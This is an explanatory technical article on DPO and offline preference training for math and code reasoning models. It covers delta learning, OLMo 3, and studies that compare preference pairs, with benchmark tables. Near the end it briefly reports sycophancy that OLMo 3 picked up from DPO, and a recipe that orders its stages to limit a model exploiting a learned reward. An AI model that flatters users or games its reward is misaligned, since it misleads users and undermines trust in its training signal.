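After DPO, the 7B Qwen model did about as well as a copy that averaged 62.5% after fine-tuning on solutions from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. But DPO did not change the 7B model's pass@8 on MATH-500, so it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Some of the gain may also come from formatting. Before any training, asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer had raised the same model's average from 16.9% to 56.7%.

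DPO barely improved Llama. A shortage of pairs can't fully explain this, because Llama solved nearly half of the MATH-500 problems at least once in eight attempts. The model family doesn't rule out gains either, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 6 points from offline DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments.

Tu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They sampled new solutions for each round, which makes the training semi-online. They compared the resulting model with two that other groups had trained from the same base model on the same number of problems, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

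| Training | MATH-500 | Minerva-Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 37.5% | 16.7% | 32.0% |
| Six rounds of DPO | 74.8% | 35.3% | 36.9% | 67.5% | 26.7% | 48.2% |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 77.2% | 33.5% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.8% |
| PURE-VR | 79.8% | 36.8% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 47.7% |

The averages are close, but they weight small tests the same as large ones. DPO's average is higher than PURE-VR's because DPO solved five more problems across AMC23 and AIME24, which together have only 70 problems. On MATH-500, DPO was 5 points behind.

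The clearer advantage was lower compute use. The six rounds took about a day on four GPUs, while SimpleRL-Zero took a day and a half on 32 faster ones. Progress had nearly stopped after three rounds, but Tu and colleagues got further gains by sampling at higher temperatures. They acknowledge that DPO lacks exploration and may not keep improving in longer training.

### Delta learning

Qwen2.5's chosen solutions were correct, but Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a chosen response can be useful even if it is worse than what the model can already produce. In what they call delta learning, preference training on some pairs improves the model even though SFT on the chosen response alone would make it worse or leave it unchanged, because the gap between the two responses indicates a direction of improvement.

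A toy experiment shows the effect. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put an average of 5.9 bold headings in each response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference labels lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1.

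Pan and colleagues' formula for the optimal DPO policy helps explain this, because it scales a response's probability by how much more common it is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, the model that writes the chosen responses solves it 30% of the time, and the one that writes the rejected responses solves it 10% of the time. Treating all correct answers as one response and all wrong answers as another, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ is correct with probability

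$$\frac{0.5 \times (0.3/0.1)}{0.5 \times (0.3/0.1) + 0.5 \times (0.7/0.9)} = 0.79.$$

Imitating the chosen responses perfectly would instead lower its success rate to 30%.

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the 8B SFT model from the *Tulu 3* recipe. They kept the recipe's prompts but replaced its responses and GPT-4o labels. Without checking the answers, they used a small model's response as the chosen one in every pair and a response from the next smaller model in the same family as the rejected one.

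| Chosen over rejected | MATH: chosen model | MATH: trained model | GSM8K: chosen model | GSM8K: trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 31.2% | – | 76.0% |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 39.6% | 40.9% | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 41.6% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.1% | 42.6% | 77.7% | 83.4% |
| Original *Tulu 3* pairs | – | 42.6% | – | 84.2% |

The best of these datasets matched the original one, whose labels alone had cost about $10,000. The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-1.5B was 10 points worse than the student, yet training the student to prefer its responses improved the student's score by almost 4 points. The MATH results are less surprising because all three models that wrote chosen responses were already better at MATH than the student. On code, HumanEval+ scores changed by less than 2 points in either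 direction.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models. The student's average score rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The student got worse in two pairings, where the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own.

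### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model is a single vector and its accuracy depends on its angle to an ideal vector. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the student's angle and those of the better and worse teachers. Training moves the student along the difference between the teachers' vectors. That difference points partly towards the ideal whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, however weak both teachers are. The student improves at first if

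$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \times \text{(overlap between the difference's errors and the student's)}.$$

With many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so the right-hand side is close to zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.8 (79.5% accuracy) and its two teachers have cosines of 0.5 (67%) and 0.3 (60%). If all three make unrelated errors, the student's accuracy peaks at 79.6% and eventually falls to 55% with too much training, so it matters when training stops. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of their errors cancel and the student can reach about 88%, which may be a reason to take both teachers from one model family.

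### OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied delta learning to a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. At the time, most teams building such models skipped preference training. For each of 200,000 prompts, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The table shows scores for the reasoning models, called OLMo 3 Think, after each stage of training.

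| Test | 7B: SFT | DPO | RL | 32B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4% | 92.4% | 95.1% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 73.5% | 76.0% | 76.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 66.2% | 70.7% | 72.5% |
| OMEGA (math) | 37.8% | 40.5% | 45.0% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 50.6% |
| HumanEval+ | 88.2% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8% | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.8% | 81.9% | 83.5% |

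DPO produced nearly all of the 7B model's improvement on LiveCodeBench and most of the 32B model's. MATH scores were already close to the ceiling, and the 7B model lost 2 points there before reinforcement learning raised its score again. OLMo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, had more room to improve. DPO raised the 7B Instruct model from 65.1% to 79.6% on MATH and from 6.7% to 23.5% on AIME 2024, but lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 20.0% to 18.8%.

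SFT on the same chosen responses lowered the ten-test average of a development version of the 7B Think model from 70.3% to 64.5%, while DPO raised it to 72.9%. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the chosen responses were weaker than the ones the model had already learned to imitate. But the teacher, Qwen3-32B, was still much stronger than the student, averaging 83.2% on these tests. The rejected responses seem to have let the student learn from a stronger model after imitation had stopped working.

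DPO also helped the reinforcement learning that came after it. On the 7B model, the average was 70.1% after SFT, 71.9% after SFT and reinforcement learning, 72.7% after SFT and DPO, and 74.1% after all three. These are single runs of 1,000 steps, so the 0.8-point gap between adding only DPO and adding only reinforcement learning means little. The benefit of DPO also varied by task. On OMEGA, which reinforcement learning targeted directly, models with and without DPO ended up at a similar level.

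Unlike in Tu and colleagues' first experiment, DPO improved OLMo 3's success over many attempts, with higher pass@$k$ on both AIME tests up to $k = 32$. One possible reason is that OLMo 3's pairs came from a stronger outside model and could introduce new approaches, whereas Qwen2.5's pairs came from its own solutions. AIME problems are also harder and leave more room for improvement.

The quality gap between chosen and rejected responses also mattered in OLMo 3. When the developers had GPT-4.1 judge responses from a pool of newer and better models, the resulting pairs worked no better than their older dataset, probably because both responses in a pair were good. Adding weak models to the pool and always rejecting the worst response raised the Instruct model's average from 55.4% to 57.4%. Delta-learning pairs gave 57.6%, and combining both kinds gave 60.4%.

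More data did not always help. Chat and logic scores peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still improving at that point. Adding more code prompts lowered code scores.

### Does the chosen answer have to be correct?

*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested delta learning on Nemotron-8B, which was already good at math. Pairs that preferred a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking either for correctness, worked about as well as pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. When the rejected responses still came from the 3B model but the chosen ones came from larger models, up to 49B, math scores barely changed, while scores on STEM questions and code rose steadily, even though all the training problems were math.

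They then took 3,500 problems and had a 4B model write both responses. They trained on all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers, including pairs in which the wrong answer was marked as preferred to the right one. Every combination beat the starting average of 71.1% on math. Pairs with a correct answer preferred to an incorrect one gave the highest score, 73.0%, and pairs of two incorrect answers gave the lowest, 71.9%. On STEM questions, the range was only 56.6% to 57.3%.

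Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. But this doesn't easily explain gains from pairs that prefer wrong answers, because wrong solutions usually contain worse reasoning too. Swapping the labels on a pair reverses the direction of the first DPO update. If training improves the model with either order, the shared part of the gain probably comes from something other than the preference. For example, both runs may have moved the 8B model away from patterns typical of the weaker 4B model, since DPO often lowers the probability of both responses.

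Chance is another possible explanation. At 90% accuracy, a single score on a 500-problem test has a standard error of 1.3 points. Averaging over seven math tests reduces the noise, but differences of a few tenths of a point still mean little. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, it did matter which response was labelled as preferred. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 63.9% to 64.3% when it learned to prefer its own responses to a 3B model's, and fell to 63.2% when they reversed the labels.

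Lee and colleagues also scored each response for qualities such as factual accuracy and how well each step follows from the last. They trained Nemotron-8B on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in one of these qualities. Accuracy on hard math problems was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with all 16,500 pairs, and the smaller sets did better on some tests. Selecting by how well each step follows from the last worked most consistently. However, 1,000 pairs were enough to raise hard-math accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Nemotron-8B may have had so little left to gain from these pairs that a few thousand of almost any kind would have been enough.

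### Conditions behind the successes

| Case | Who wrote the responses | How pairs were labelled | Starting model | Later online stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | The model itself | Checked answers | SFT model | Yes |
| Tu and colleagues, one round | The model itself | Checked answers | Base model, 64% on MATH-500 | No |
| Geng and colleagues | Two smaller models | Model size | SFT model, 76% on GSM8K | No |
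| OLMo 3 Think 7B | A larger and a smaller model | Model size | SFT model, 94% on MATH | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Models of various sizes | Model size or checked answers | Reasoning model, 71% on math | No |

All of these models could already solve many of the problems. By contrast, the Code Llama model that collapsed under offline DPO had solved only 15% of its CodeContests problems beforehand.

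The responses did not have to come from the model being trained. OLMo 3 learned from responses by other models, including Qwen3-32B. But its SFT data already included long solutions from QwQ-32B, another Qwen model, so it probably did not assign very low probability to Qwen3-32B's text when DPO started.

A large accuracy gap between two models can partly replace an answer checker. Qwen3-32B solves 80.3% of AIME 2024 problems and Qwen3-0.6B solves 11.2%. If their successes were independent, the larger model would be right in 97% of the pairs with exactly one correct answer. For Qwen2.5-3B and 1.5B on GSM8K, the same calculation gives only 64%, yet Geng and colleagues still saw a gain of 7 points. A large number of labels can be enough to improve a model even if they are right only somewhat more often than wrong.

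Offline pairs can improve reasoning without a later online stage, but that stage can repair some of the damage DPO does. OLMo 3 Think 7B's score for following precise instructions fell from 77.9% to 75.9% after DPO, then rose to 88.2% after reinforcement learning. But Blank and colleagues found that the sycophancy OLMo 3 had picked up from DPO remained.

### Preference training in late 2026

Recent recipes differ on whether to include a preference stage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that teams working on verifiable reasoning and agents often go straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning. It describes preference training as better suited to shaping taste than correctness, which it shapes poorly. OLMo 3's gains on AIME and LiveCodeBench are a clear exception.

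*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, does preference training online. It takes only the prompts from a public preference dataset, samples new responses, and scores them with a reward model for GRPO. This stage comes last because a model can learn to exploit a learned reward, and a late stage gives it less time to do so.

*Limite 1B* (2026) kept an offline stage and placed it early, right after training on a larger model's outputs and before reinforcement learning. The stage uses about 18,000 pairs (140 updates of 128 pairs each) and averages log-probabilities over tokens. Averaging led to degenerate responses in the *ECHO* experiments, but *Limite 1B* uses a $\beta$ of 5, so its updates nearly stop at a much smaller gap of 1 nat per token.
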